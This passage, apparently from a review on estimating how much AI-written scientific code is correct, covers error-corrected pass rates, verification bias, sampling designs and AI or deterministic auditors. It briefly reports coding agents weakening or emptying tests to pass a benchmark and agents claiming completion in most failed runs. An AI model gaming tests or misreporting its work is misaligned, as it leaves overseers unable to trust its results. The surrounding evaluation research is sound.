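The estimate can also be too high. If a physicist checks the formulas and a software engineer checks the indexing, their lists may hardly overlap even if together they have found nearly every error. So the method works best with reviewers who have similar skills and look for the same things, although such reviewers are also the most likely to miss the same errors. A high estimate from similar reviewers is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that few errors remain.

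It also needs at least two lists of errors for the same program to compare, so it can't be used with a yes-or-no verdict from one expert, as in CodeDistiller.

### The same code under several time limits

Neither Brodeur and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues varied the time limit, so their results don't show how many more errors an expert would catch with an hour instead of ten minutes, or a day instead of an hour. Comparing the two experiments doesn't help, because their tasks and measures differed. The seven-hour teams missed 78% of the known errors in long analyses by other researchers, while the ten-minute students passed 29.6% of the wrong programs, which were short solutions to puzzles.

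The missing experiment would have domain experts review the same scientific programs under several time limits, with a different expert for each limit so that nobody sees a program twice. The researchers would then verify every program as exhaustively as possible, including those that all the experts had passed. If they verified only the programs that some expert had questioned, errors that everyone missed would count as correct code, and the measured miss rate would be too low at every time limit. The set should also include many correct programs, because experts with more time may report more false errors as well as more real ones.

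## What does an expert's approval say about the true success rate?

The share of programs that an expert approves usually differs from the share that is correct, because the expert passes some wrong programs and fails some correct ones. Screening tests for diseases make the same two kinds of error. Epidemiologists use a standard formula to work out how many people have a disease from how many test positive, and it works equally well for code reviews when the reviewer's error rates are known.

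### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose an AI system writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct. An expert approves 90% of the correct programs (54) and 30% of the wrong ones (12), for a total of 66.

Someone who knows only the 66 passes and the two error rates can estimate how many of the 100 programs are correct. If all 100 were wrong, about 30 would pass. Replacing a wrong program with a correct one raises the expected number of passes by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The expert passed 36 more than 30, and 36/0.6 = 60, so about 60 programs are correct.

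In symbols, let *p* be the share of programs that are correct, *s* the share of correct programs that the expert passes, and *f* the share of wrong programs that the expert passes. The observed pass rate *a* is then

*a* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive for HIV. The test gives some false positives, and the corrected estimate is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the study that measured the false positive rate included only 32 uninfected people. A team that wants to correct the results of a code review has the same difficulty,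 because it needs many programs that it knows are wrong.

Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates when nobody has measured them, and excluding any that are inconsistent with the observed pass rate. For example, an expert who passes every correct program (*s* = 1) and a share *f* of the wrong ones must pass at least a share *f* of all programs, so *f* can't be higher than the observed pass rate, except by chance.

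An uncorrected pass rate can also be too low. This happens when *p* is above *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*), the point where the two kinds of error cancel out because *f*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *s*)*p*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same error rates as above, where the balance point is 75%. A system that is right 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 66%, but one right 90% of the time gets 84%.

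### CodeDistiller's success rates, recalculated

Jansen and colleagues report their expert's verdicts on a scale that covers all 250 repositories. The published rate is the share of repositories that the LLM judge passed, multiplied by the share of the 50 reviewed examples that the expert approved. Dividing one by the other recovers the expert's own counts:

| Model | Passed by the LLM judge, of 250 | Ran, according to the expert, of 50 | Approved by the expert, of 50 | Published success rate |
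|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 (61.6%) | 24 | 21 (42%) | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 176 (70.4%) | 49 | 43 (86%) | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (75.6%) | 50 | 49 (98%) | 74.1% |

Nobody has measured *s* and *f* for this expert. Suppose the expert passed every correct example and 30% of the wrong ones, about the rate Wen and colleagues found for students with ten minutes per program. Claude's 98% then becomes (0.98 − 0.3)/0.7, or 97%. GPT-5's 86% becomes 80%, and GPT-OSS-120B's 42% becomes 17%. The correction is small for Claude because the expert rejected only 2% of its examples, and if those were 70% of the wrong ones, only about 3% were wrong.

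If *f* is 0.9, Claude's 98% becomes 80%. A value that high is possible if the wrong examples that the LLM judge passed also looked right to the expert. But it can't apply to the other two models, because the expert would then have passed at least about 90% of their examples. If *f* were the same for all three models, it could be at most about 0.42, and Claude's corrected rate would still be about 97%. So the expert's approval rate for Claude can be far too high only if the expert was much more likely to pass Claude's wrong programs than those of GPT-OSS-120B.

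### Why false acceptance differs between models

The table gives one reason to expect such a difference. The expert rejected 29 GPT-OSS-120B examples, and 26 of them had not run properly, which is easy to see. Six of the seven rejected GPT-5 examples had run, and so had the only rejected Claude example.

It therefore makes more sense to apply the 30% only to examples that ran. For GPT-OSS-120B, the expert approved 21 of the 24 that ran, or 87.5%. The formula lowers this to 82%, or about 20 correct examples. That is 39% of all 50 examples, much closer to the expert's 42% than to the 17% from the cruder calculation. The same method gives 81% for GPT-5 and again 97% for Claude.

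In this calculation, the expert is equally good at judging every program that runs. But if crashes are counted as wrong examples, the expert passes about 4% of the wrong examples from GPT-OSS-120B, 27% from GPT-5 and 30% from Claude.

Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to see in programs that do run. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of language models that check other models' solutions, reports that the checkers rejected fewer of the wrong solutions when these came from stronger models. Strong models tended to carry an early mistake consistently through to the end, while weak ones often contradicted themselves. A human expert who looks for inconsistencies would probably have similar trouble.

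Medicine has a related problem called the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that a test developed where a disease is common typically misses more cases but gives fewer false positives when used where the disease is rare. In code review, a model that seldom writes correct programs corresponds to the setting where the disease is rare. Its failures tend to be obvious, so reviewers approve few of them.

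Models also differ in behavior that has little to do with how subtle their mistakes are. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a framework for numerical computing, counts a task as passed if the test suite passes after the agent's changes. An audit found that some agents had added empty tests, weakened existing ones or submitted patches that did nothing. The pass rates of Qwen3 (22.1%) and Gemini 3.1 (31.7%) are therefore looser upper limits on real success than those of the other agents.

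*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a checker's false-acceptance rate must be measured on mistakes made by the model under evaluation. A team evaluating Claude therefore can't correct the expert's verdict with a rate measured on planted errors. It also can't safely use a rate measured on GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes.

### What 49 out of 50 leaves open

Even if a reviewer judged all 50 examples correctly, the true success rate would remain uncertain because the sample is small. For 49 successes out of 50, the usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 94% to 102%, and the upper end is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula generally understates the uncertainty in small evaluations, and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval for 49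 out of 50 is 89.5% to 99.6%, and the more cautious exact method gives 89.4% to 99.9%.

These intervals account only for chance in which examples were sampled, not for the reviewer's errors. Correcting for those errors widens the interval because the formula divides by *s* − *f*. If *s* is 1 and *f* is exactly 0.3, the Wilson interval becomes 85% to 99.5%. If *f* is 0.9, it becomes 0% to 96%, which barely narrows the range of possible true rates.

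Adding more quick reviews doesn't solve this problem. If the expert had reviewed 5,000 examples and approved 98%, the uncorrected interval would be less than one percentage point wide, but the true rate could still be 97% or 80%, depending on *f*.

### Examples that nobody reviewed

The published rates also depend on examples the expert never saw. The LLM judge rejected 61 of Claude's 250 attempts, and the 74.1% rate counts all of them as failures. If a tenth of them worked, Claude's true success rate would be about 2.4 percentage points higher.

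A working example that the judge rejects never enters the library, so the library's users can't benefit from it. The 74.1% therefore needs no correction for the judge's false rejections when it is used to measure how many repositories gained a usable example. But it underestimates how often Claude can write one if the judge rejected any that worked.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when people with a positive test are more likely to get a definitive examination than people with a negative one. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out everyone who wasn't examined makes a test look better than it is at detecting disease and worse than it is at identifying healthy people.

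In the extreme case, nobody with a negative result gets the examination. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* points out that researchers then can't estimate the test's true-positive or false-positive rate. The same applies to CodeDistiller's LLM judge, because the expert reviewed only examples the judge had passed. Checking a handful of rejected examples would be of limited help. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that the standard corrections work poorly when a test wrongly clears only a few people.

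*CodeAssay* (2026) shows that checking only the passes can be misleading. Its team audited the tests in a coding benchmark and then regraded 1,890 programs. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate hardly changed. Regrading only the programs that initially passed would have lowered the pass rate by more than four percentage points.

The expert reviewed 50 repositories, all chosen from those where the judge had passed all three models' examples, so they may have been easier than the others. The judge passed only 154 of GPT-OSS-120B's examples, so at most 154 repositories could qualify. At least 35 of Claude's 189 accepted examples therefore could not have been reviewed, and the number may be much larger if the models failed on different repositories.

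Those 35 come from repositories where at least one other model failed, so they are probably harder. If Claude was right on 80% of them and on 98% of the other 154, its overall success rate would be 71.6%. If it was right on only half of the 35, the rate would be 67.4%. Both calculations treat the expert's verdicts as correct.

### Verifying a random subsample

The remedy for both the reviewer's errors and the gaps in the sample is to verify a random selection of programs thoroughly, including some that the quick review rejected, and use the results to correct the quick verdicts on all of them. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. Here is an invented example in which an expert gives 400 programs a quick review, and a team then verifies one in eight from each group:

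| Quick verdict | Programs | Verified thoroughly | Found correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 320 | 40 | 32 |
| Fail | 80 | 10 | 1 |

Since 32 of the 40 verified passes were correct, about 256 of all 320 passes should be correct. By the same reasoning, about 8 of the 80 fails should be correct too. That gives an estimated 264 correct programs out of 400, or 66%, compared with the 80% that the expert passed.

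Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, reaches the same result by correcting the overall pass rate for the error measured on the verified programs. The quick review passed 40 of the 50 verified programs, but only 33 were correct, so it overstated the success rate by 14 percentage points. Subtracting 14 points from the overall pass rate of 80% gives 66%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method is unbiased however inaccurate the quick verdicts are, as long as the team picks the verified programs at random. The team doesn't need to know *s* or *f* beforehand.

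Thorough verification takes most of the time. If a quick review takes 15 minutes and a thorough one takes eight hours, quickly reviewing all 400 programs takes 100 hours, and thoroughly verifying 50 of them takes another 400 hours. Thoroughly verifying all 400 would take 3,200 hours.

The team could also skip the quick reviews and verify a random sample of programs. The 33 correct programs out of 50 would give the same 66%, but with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Using the quick verdicts as well lowers this to 5.6. To get the same precision from thorough checks alone, the team would have to verify about 72 programs, which would take 576 hours instead of 500. In this example, the quick reviews save 76 hours, or 13%. They would save more if they were more accurate or if an LLM judge did them, using almost no expert time.

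For CodeDistiller, checking one in eight of Claude's examples would mean verifying about 24 that the judge accepted and 8 that it rejected. At eight hours each, this would take 256 hours for one model. The resulting estimate of the success rate would be rough, but it would account for the harder repositories and the judge's false rejections.

### What the recent work on AI evaluation adds

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly applied these methods to AI evaluation, usually to correct an LLM judge's verdicts with a smaller set of human labels. They disagree somewhat about which correction to use.

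Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen formula. It stays unbiased even if the verified programs come from an older batch with a different share of correct programs, provided *s* and *f* haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation. But when a new model writes the programs, *f* is quite likely to change, so a fresh random sample is safer with either method.

With a fresh random sample, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice because it gives more precise estimates, as Chen and colleagues show. It can also give less weight to the quick verdicts when they are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that with a suitable weight, the result is at least as precise as an estimate from the verified cases alone.

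The Rogan–Gladen formula has no such guarantee. Lee and colleagues compare it with using the human labels directly. Their result implies that a cheap reviewer that is equally accurate on correct and wrong programs must be more than about 85% accurate before the correction can do better, even with unlimited free reviews. None of the seven LLM judges they tested met their condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. One did on an easier benchmark.

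They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points. The example uses an observed pass rate of 30% and *f* = 0.3, where the corrected rate is about zero and part of the interval is cut off. At a pass rate of 70%, their formula gives an interval about 17 points wide for 200 labels split evenly between correct and wrong cases. Estimating the rate directly from 200 random labels would give an interval about 13 points wide.

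*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. This limit may well apply to a reviewer of code from a very strong model.

A simple design captures most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend sorting cases into groups by their automatic score, checking the same fraction of each group, and weighting the results by group size, as in the example with 400 programs. In their main comparisons, which used ten groups, adding a correction like the one used in prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Programs could be sorted into more than two groups if the expert also rated their confidence, as Wen and colleagues'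 students did on a five-step scale.

One option is to spend most of the thorough checks on programs the expert was unsure about. Liu and colleagues found that such uneven checking sometimes helps a lot, but can backfire when programs with confident scores have varied outcomes. Silent errors can create this problem, because the expert may be confident about the programs that contain them.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many verified cases a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to leaderboards that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next.

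Most of this work treats the human verdict as the truth. That is reasonable when the question is which answer people prefer, but an expert's quick verdict on scientific code is only a proxy for whether the code is correct. If a team corrects an LLM judge with quick expert reviews, it estimates how many programs the expert would have passed, including those passed by mistake. CodeDistiller's published rates are estimates of this kind. To estimate how many programs are correct, some of the checks have to be much more thorough.

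### When a flawed review still ranks systems correctly

Many evaluations only need to show which of two systems is better, and a flawed review can often do that. If *s* and *f* are the same for both systems, the difference between their expected pass rates is (*s* − *f*) times the difference between their true success rates. The better system therefore has the higher expected pass rate whenever *s* is greater than *f*. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any number of systems, but also proves that it isn't guaranteed on scales with three or more levels, such as AutoMat's scores from 1 to 5, even if the judge treats every system alike.

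Expert approval rates may rank two systems correctly but make the difference between them hard to detect. Suppose the systems have true success rates of 60% and 70%, and the expert approves every correct program and 90% of the wrong ones. The expected approval rates are then 96% and 97%. If the expert reviewed 50 programs from each system, the better system would have, on average, half a program more approved.

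Approval rates can rank two systems in the wrong order when *f* differs between them. Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and the expert passes 10% of its wrong programs, while system B is right 60% of the time and the expert passes half of its wrong programs. If the expert passes all correct programs, the approval rate is 73% for A and 80% for B. Vossler and colleagues work out when approval rates rank the systems correctly whatever the true success rates are. The main requirement is that the reviewer is at least as lenient with the better system as with the worse one, for both correct and wrong programs.

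Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and the LLM judge Mistral Large marked their responses. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's marks put it 12.7 points behind. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*s* − *f* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen).

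Correcting both models with a single set of error rates made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval that ran from Gemma trailing by 63 points to leading by 53. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples ranked the models correctly but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge assessed them. The judge still gave Gemma significantly lower raw marks. A small lead in a review is therefore weak evidence, even when the error rates look similar.

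CodeDistiller's ranking is fairly robust to false acceptance. If the expert failed no correct examples, Claude did better than GPT-5 on the 50 shared repositories unless the expert passed at least 86% of Claude's wrong examples. This holds even if every GPT-5 example that passed was correct. For the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B, the threshold is about 97%.

Claude's lead over GPT-5 could also be due to chance. If the one repository where Claude failed was also among GPT-5's seven failures, the expert's verdicts differ on six repositories, all in Claude's favour. Two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. If GPT-5 succeeded where Claude failed, the split is seven to one, and equally good models would produce one that uneven about 7% of the time.

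## Can AI reviewers and automated checks fill the gap?

Language models read code much faster than people, so many teams want an LLM judge to take over some expert reviews. They usually justify this by showing that the judge agrees with experts. In the side-by-side comparisons described earlier, Jansen and colleagues asked their expert and an LLM judge which of two experiments was more accurate, sounder and more complete, and allowed ties. The expert took several weeks to compare the 50 pairs.

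They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Let *p*ₒ be the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of verdicts at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.77 for accuracy, 0.70 for soundness and 0.62 for completeness. Suppose both raters preferred the version with the CodeDistiller example 53% of the time and the baseline 22% of the time, which is roughly the mix in the paper, and otherwise called a tie. They would then agree on 39% of pairs by chance, and the three kappas would correspond to agreement on about 43, 41 and 38 of the 50 pairs.

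Kappa depends heavily on the mix of verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of reviews of Nature-family papers, pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, about the same rate as 43 out of 50. Their kappa was only 0.28 because they rated most criticisms correct and would often have agreed by chance. In CodeDistiller's main evaluation, the LLM judge had passed all 50 of the Claude examples that the expert reviewed, and the expert approved 49. They agreed on 98% of the examples, but kappa is 0 because any judge that passes everything would have agreed with the expert just as often.

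Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the judge agrees with the expert, including when the expert is wrong. Two raters who trust well-known libraries would both prefer the alloy calculation that gave 5.428%, although an equally standard table of radii gives 3.60%. Choosing the better of two experiments also differs from deciding whether a program is correct, because both experiments may be wrong. When checking for correctness, the expert rejected 29 of the 50 GPT-OSS-120B examples that the judge had passed.

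### An AI auditor against executed tests

Dong checked an AI auditor's judgments against executable tests rather than another opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for single steps of SciCode's research problems, and Dong used 81 that failed the benchmark's tests and 150 that passed. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each program eight times without seeing the tests. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading produced an objection serious enough to block it.

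The auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs, but also 68.7% of the correct ones. The task description had opened with the whole research problem, and the auditor sometimes objected that a single step did not solve all of it. Dong then rewrote the description to name the step as the deliverable, and left the programs unchanged.

| Task description | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Difference, in points |
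|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% | 19.0 |
| Single step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 36.8 |
| Single step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 41.9 |

The last column equals *s* − *f* from the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it measures how well the auditor tells correct programs from wrong ones. The new wording nearly doubled this difference. Reading each program eight times instead of once lowered it slightly, because the extra readings raised real detections by 11 points and false alarms by 16.

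False alarms matter most when most of the code is correct. If 80 of 100 programs are correct, eight readings at the rates for the single-step description would flag about 15 of the 20 wrong programs and 29 of the correct ones. About two-thirds of the flags would be false, and someone would have to investigate each one. Some of these alarms may be justified, since SciCode's tests have defects. A sample of 20 flags on code counted as correct included real mismatches between the program and the written task.

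One sentence in the auditor's instructions can have a similarly large effect. In a separate study of short general-purpose programs, when Dong told the auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover, the share of defective programs flagged in eight readings rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, but the share of correct programs flagged also rose, from 16.0% to 36.7%. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the auditor's instructions.

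### Errors that appear in every file

Dong also packaged each of 74 correct programs with its inputs, a run log, a results file and a short report, then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the files were inconsistent, for instance because a number had changed sign in one of them. In the other 25, which Dong calls fabrications, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

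A deterministic check (ordinary code applying a fixed rule) traced each reported number back to its source. It caught all 49 inconsistent reports and raised no false alarms, but it missed all 25 fabrications because the files in those cases all agreed with one another. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases. It usually worked out the answer from the program and its inputs, in one case calculating a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

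Re-execution exposed all but 4 of the 74 faults, and those 4 were tiny changes to outputs near zero. It caught so many because the programs were correct and only the reported numbers were wrong. The auditor's task was also easy in one respect, because each result was a single number or a list of at most ten, whereas nobody can work out a molecular dynamics run this way.

The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 packages that Dong had built as clean examples. On inspection, 8 of those flags were right. Some reports, for example, named a file as the source of inputs that were written into the program itself. Part of the apparent false-alarm rate therefore came from mistakes in the test material.

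In a third study, on data tables, the deterministic validator and the auditor caught partly different faults. Dong planted a fault in 140 small tables and left 140 others clean. The validator, which was based on the data's documentation, flagged 92 of the faulty tables, and the auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112 faulty tables and 4 clean ones. The auditor caught a unit error in one table, which gave an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres, an impossible result. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which the validator caught easily, and neither could detect values shuffled between rows.

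An AI agent designed and ran all these studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated the auditor's findings. This matters little for the counts of flagged items, which are based on executed tests and planted faults, but more for the claim that 21 of the 23 flags on fabrications had a sound reason.

### What AI readers find in code that people skip

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. They judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 83.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 81.9% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92.3% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79.1% for the one they rated lowest. Picking the best reviewer after reading the reviews probably inflates the 92.3% figure. The three models are also about a year old. The percentages don't measure what share of a paper's errors a reviewer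 found.

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists rated 81.8% of these correct. Of 132 comments that praised something specific in the AI reviews, 28 praised the AI reviewers for reading the submitted source code. The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 critical comments, was that an AI review showed poor knowledge of the field's norms. Another 37 were about reviews that called something missing when the paper contained it. In one case, an AI review criticized an air pollution paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described its correction for that bias in detail.

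Human reviewers can miss errors in code even when they can read it. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, four Claude agents with different instructions reviewed 72 student projects. About five graduate students had also reviewed each project, with access to its source code. One disease model used the number of infected people, instead of the number recovered, to calculate how many lost their immunity. All four agents found this error, but the student reviewers did not. The program also failed to subtract these people from the recovered group, so the total population grew. Only two of the agents noticed this, and another proposed an incorrect fix.

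The students in turn raised 271 problems that all four agents missed. More than half were about what a statistical result meant or whether the argument was coherent. For example, an agent might confirm that a program had computed a likelihood curve properly but not recognize that a flat curve meant the data couldn't determine the parameter. On average, each agent found only 32% to 36% of the problems in the human reviews.

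The agents' instructions affected which problems they found more than how many. One project was presented as a comparison of an epidemic model with and without immigration, but the code never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so both runs almost certainly used the original. The agent without special instructions found this error, but the three given a checklist of good statistical practice missed it. The researchers checked only selected findings by hand, so nobody knows what share of all the agents' objections was correct.

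### Errors that similar models share

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they all notice the same things. When two AI reviewers assessed the same Nature-family paper, about 21% of the possible pairs of their criticisms made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the places that human reviewers criticized but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

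The problem is more serious when an agent tests its own code. Hamdi and colleagues studied 249 trials in which an agent submitted a wrong finite element program after running its own checks. In 73.1% of the trials, the checks covered too little of the task, and in 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program, so they could not detect it. LLM judges assigned these categories, which overlap.

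Writing correct code and writing good tests were also separate skills. The model that was best at coding wrote correct programs in 87.1% of its attempts, but its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the known faulty versions only 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the best tester. In an exploratory experiment, Hamdi and colleagues assigned coding and testing to separate agents. The estimated chance of three correct attempts in a row rose to 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any agent that did both.

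A reviewer from a different developer may have different blind spots, but the evidence for this is hard to interpret. In Dong's SciCode study, the model that wrote the programs also audited them. Given the single-step description, it flagged about 26% of the defective programs and 18% of the correct ones, so it could barely tell them apart. But it was also a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Terra, and that may explain the result just as well as a shared blind spot would. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced documents and code with planted errors, and models from several developers reviewed them. Their combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the errors.

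Giving an AI reviewer tools can help more than adding another opinion, because running a calculation produces evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 357 errors planted in 30 preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, the agent Claude Code found more of the mathematical and numerical errors than a single call to a Claude model.

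An AI reviewer can also reject a faulty program for the wrong reason. In *Solver to System* (2026), an expert on differential equations read 20 explanations from models that had correctly called a corrupted solver invalid. Of the ten written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, four contained false claims about the code. An LLM judge counted six for the same explanations. A rejection with a false explanation still counts as a success if only the verdict is scored, but the explanation can mislead whoever has to repair the program about where the fault is.

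### When an agent reports success

An agent usually ends its work on a program with a summary of what it did, and a reviewer who is short on time may rely on that summary. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested how reliable such statements are on 97 scientific workflows, such as quantum chemistry calculations and the analysis of microscope images. Ten models attempted the workflows in Claude Code, producing 970 runs. The final message contained language claiming completion in 641 (75.5%) of the 849 runs that failed and in 90.1% of the 121 that passed.

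These figures imply that about 750 runs claimed completion and about 109 of those had passed. A claim of completion raises the chance that a run passed only from 12.5% to 14.5%. A run failed if even one required file or result fell short, and many failed runs had done most of the work. But even among runs that scored below 50 out of 100, 61.2% ended with a claim of completion.

Error messages during a run are no better a guide to whether it will pass. At least one tool error occurred in 94.2% of the runs that passed and 80.7% of those that failed. An agent that hits an error and fixes it may end up with a better program than one that never had the error.

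Automatic acceptance inside an agent's own loop has a similar weakness. In *More with Less* (2026), two systems translated scientific programs and checked each result by compiling it, running it and inspecting its output. A language model then reviewed 999 of the results more strictly and rejected 117 that had passed the simpler check. The most common problems were placeholders in place of real code (31), numerical errors (28) and programs that skipped the verification step (25). The stricter reviewer could also be wrong, but a person can easily confirm a placeholder.

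### Checks prepared in advance

A team that reviews many similar programs can write its checks once and reuse them, for example in a linter, a tool that scans code for known kinds of mistake. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a linter that looks for 66 faults in scientific Python code. A large model writes a question about each fault, and a small model that fits on a single graphics card answers the questions for each file. One question is whether a program uses its test data when it calculates the averages for rescaling its training data, which would make the trained model's accuracy look higher than it is.

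On test files made for these questions, the tool was right 97.7% of the time. On notebooks that people had labelled, it found every case of the rescaling fault, but only 65% of its alarms were right. On code from published papers, another language model confirmed 62% of the alarms in one set and 54% in a second set that Samsonau had held back until the questions were final. Only 5 of the 21 alarms that the tool marked as critical held up, or about one real fault for every three false alarms, so scientists may stop reading them.

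Checks based on physical laws and equations rarely raise false alarms, but they may miss what goes wrong in practice. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prepared 14 checks for seven SciCode tasks, using rules stated in the tasks. The checks accepted every program known to be correct and caught all seven faults the team had planted, but they found a problem in only one of seven programs that had failed the benchmark. The planted faults were the kind the checks targeted, while real programs fail in other ways.

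Ning and colleagues also tested whether ready-made checks help an agent repair a program. Across 15 tasks, agents with the checks completed 29 of 30 repairs, and agents given only the same rules in writing completed 26 of 30. The agents with the checks did better on three tasks and worse on one, a difference that chance could easily produce. In another set of 12 tasks, each group completed 13 of 24 repairs.

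### Dividing the work between programs, models and experts

The most explicit attempt to combine these methods comes from the developers of PETSc, a library for solving large systems of equations on parallel computers. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts each program through 14 evaluators in three stages, ordered from least to most resource-intensive.

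In the first stage, the code must pass four checks or score zero: it must compile, run to the end, use memory safely and call the library correctly. The second stage measures running time and numerical accuracy. A relative error ε earns an accuracy score of e^(−ε/0.001), so an error of 0.01% scores 0.90, one of 0.1% scores 0.37 and one of 1% scores almost zero. The third stage rates qualities such as readability, choice of method and error handling. Six of its eight evaluators use a language model, and the other two apply fixed rules.

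Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 made 54 attempts at six problems, without a chance to revise. The gates stopped 25 of them, always because the program failed to compile or crashed, so nearly half needed no further reading. The gates would spare reviewers less reading with a system such as CodeDistiller, whose agent revises its program until it runs.

The later stages have weaker support. The accuracy score needs a reference solution, which the team wrote by hand for each problem. A new simulation wouldn't have one. Correctness makes up only 35% of the total score. On one problem, Gemini wrote clean code that gave inaccurate numbers, and a typical attempt still scored about 49 out of 100. To test the language model's ratings, Zhang and colleagues had a second model rate the same programs, and the total scores changed by 1.1 points on average. But those ratings make up a minority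 of the total, which limits how far the total could move, and two models can share a bias. The team has not yet compared the ratings with those of PETSc experts.

Together, these studies suggest an order for reviewing scientific code in general. Deterministic checks come first and cover anything with an exact rule, such as whether the code runs, whether each reported number matches the log, and whether the data stay within possible ranges. An AI reviewer, preferably not the model that wrote the code, then compares the program with a precise description of its task and runs calculations where it can. Finally, the expert examines the disputed passages, checks the code against the conventions of the field, and judges what the results mean.

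If 80 of 100 programs are correct, then by Dong's figures for a single reading, the AI reader flags about 12 of the 20 wrong programs and 16 of the correct ones. An expert who reads only those 28 can spend more than three times as long on each than if they read all 100. But even if the expert judges all 28 correctly, about 8 wrong programs remain among the 72 unflagged ones, so the expert also has to check some of those.

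Researchers have tested several parts of this arrangement separately. In Dong's study of data tables, deterministic checks and an AI reader together caught more planted faults than either did alone. In the student projects, AI and human reviewers found largely different problems. The evidence that a separate testing agent helps comes from one exploratory experiment. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, with an expert at the end, on scientific programs with known errors. The closest evidence is discouraging, since the AI-assisted teams in the 2024 trial found fewer major errors than teams without AI, although they used much older models and had no set order of work. An expert who receives a list of AI findings might use the time saved to look further, or might only check the list.

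## How should a time-restricted review be reported?

Many readers learn the result of a code review from one sentence in an abstract, so the sentence has to specify what kind of check produced the result. Four papers about AI-written code handle this differently.

### What would a reader of the abstract conclude?

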